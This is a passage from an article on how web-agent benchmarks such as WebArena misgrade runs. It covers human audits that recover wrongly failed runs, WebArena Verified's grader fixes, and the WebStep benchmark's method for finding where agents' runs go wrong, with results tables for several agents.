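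Dong and colleagues did not audit runs marked as successes, so their study can't show whether scores are too low overall. That depends on both kinds of error. If a benchmark reports a success rate $r$, a share $a$ of its passes are wrong, and a share $b$ of its failures are wrong, the true rate is

$$r\,(1 - a) + (1 - r)\,b$$

Both shares can be estimated for WebArena from AgentRewardBench, a collection of 1,302 expert-graded runs that also supplied Dong and colleagues' web runs. In Xue and colleagues' figures, WebArena's rules passed an average of 26.1% of the runs by four agents, while the experts passed 38.3%. The experts rejected 21% of the runs that the rules had passed. For the formula to give 38.3%, about 24% of the runs that the rules failed must have been successful, which is close to Dong and colleagues' 5 out of 23. WebArena's rules therefore rejected far more good runs than they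 accepted bad ones.

The agents in that collection are old, but the problem persists with newer ones. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.5 on a 165-task version of WebArena with two step limits, with and without written directions for similar tasks. They had people review every failed run.

| Set-up | Passed by the benchmark | Passed after human review |
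|---|---|---|
| 15 steps | 49 | 58 |
| 15 steps, with directions | 49 | 61 |
| 25 steps | 43 | 57 |
| 25 steps, with directions | 51 | 63 |

The review added 9 to 14 successes per set-up, or 5.45 to 8.49 points. Some agents had given a correct answer in the wrong format, and others had made the right change to the site but the grader did not detect it. These grading errors also distorted comparisons. By the benchmark's count, the agent without directions completed six fewer tasks when it had ten more steps, but after the review the difference was one task. The reviewers checked only failures, so their corrections could only raise the scores.

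To remove these errors, *WebArena Verified* (2025) audited every WebArena task, clarified ambiguous instructions and repaired faulty checks. The new version recognises different ways of writing the same date, amount or address, so "Jan" matches "January". If a task changes something on the site, the grader checks what the site has stored. The agent must also state whether it retrieved information, changed something or only navigated, which catches agents that open the right page but don't return the data. In a test on one agent, these changes reduced the number of wrongly failed runs by about 11%.

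According to ServiceNow's documentation, the grader uses a recording of the traffic between the browser and the site, and no language model. Testers can therefore grade an old run again after correcting a task, even if the site is no longer running. However, the grader requires a strict answer format, and an agent that does the work but ignores the format will fail.

### Finding where a run went wrong

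A correct verdict doesn't explain why a run failed. Dong and colleagues assigned a cause to most of the 122 genuine failures in their audit. They attributed 39.3% to agents that didn't check or respond to the results of their actions, 35.2% to bad planning, and 13.9% to faulty execution, such as clicking the wrong element. The most common single problem, at 29.5%, was repeating an action that had no effect. One agent on WorkArena clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page kept showing no results. These shares are rough because the two models that labelled the runs agreed much less about causes than about verdicts.

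Gan and colleagues' reviewers looked for the first consequential error, meaning the earliest mistake that seriously reduced the agent's chance of finishing in the steps it had left. In our earlier example, that was the click on the "Aria" filter. Finding such an error requires a person to read the whole run.

In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Chung, Byun and colleagues (2026) avoid having to reconstruct runs from screenshots by building websites that keep their own records. Their benchmark, WebStep, has ten artificial sites and 1,800 tasks. Each site runs on a simple model of its possible states. When the agent clicks, the software moves to the next state and redraws the page from it. The software can therefore record exactly which products the agent opened, which details the agent could see and what it finally did.

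Every task has exactly one correct item. Many also have distractors that look the same in a list and differ only on their own pages, for example in the delivery terms. This lets Chung and colleagues split success into finding the item and then completing the task. They count the item as found if the last product page the agent opened before its final action was the correct one. The table shows how often agents found the item and, when they did, how often they completed the task.

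| Agent | Success | Found the item | Finished after finding it | Average actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fara-7B | 35.7% | 47.3% | 75.0% | 18.9 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 34.4% | 43.3% | 78.6% | 28.3 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 37.1% | 49.2% | 73.9% | 35.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 58.2% | 66.3% | 86.7% | 22.1 |
| OpenAI's agent, GPT-5.4 | 82.7% | 89.4% | 92.4% | 19.7 |
| Anthropic's agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.3% | 91.0% | 93.7% | 14.3 |

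The three small agents have nearly the same success rate but behave differently. UI-TARS found the right item more often than GUI-Owl but was worse at finishing the task. Fara took about half as many actions as UI-TARS and saw the fewest relevant details of any agent, so it probably needs to look around more before it decides.

The table also shows that finding the right item more often would help GUI-Owl most. If it always found the item, and then finished the task as often as it does now after finding it, its success rate would be about 79%. If it only improved at finishing, and completed every task on which it now finds the right item, the rate would rise to about 43%.

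To locate the mistakes, Chung and colleagues compared failed and successful runs of the same task and found the last state they had in common. When a failed run took a wrong turn there, the agent most often opened the wrong item. GUI-Owl also went wrong by using a filter in 31% of these cases, while Fara and UI-TARS each started another search in about 30%. In other runs, the agent acted too soon. The small agents had skipped a necessary search in 10% to 16% of those runs, compared with 1% to 3% for the two strongest agents. The point where two runs diverge isn't always the mistake that made one fail, because an agent that opens the wrong product can still go back.

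The differences between agents also grew on harder tasks. When the number of distractors rose from one to three, the two strongest agents found the right item about 10% less often, while the others found it 26% to 49% less often.

WebStep's sites don't change by themselves or load content late, and its tasks involve no dragging, so the benchmark can't measure how often these cause failures. The method also works only on sites built for it, so on a real shop's website, testers still need a person or a judge to work out where the agent went wrong.
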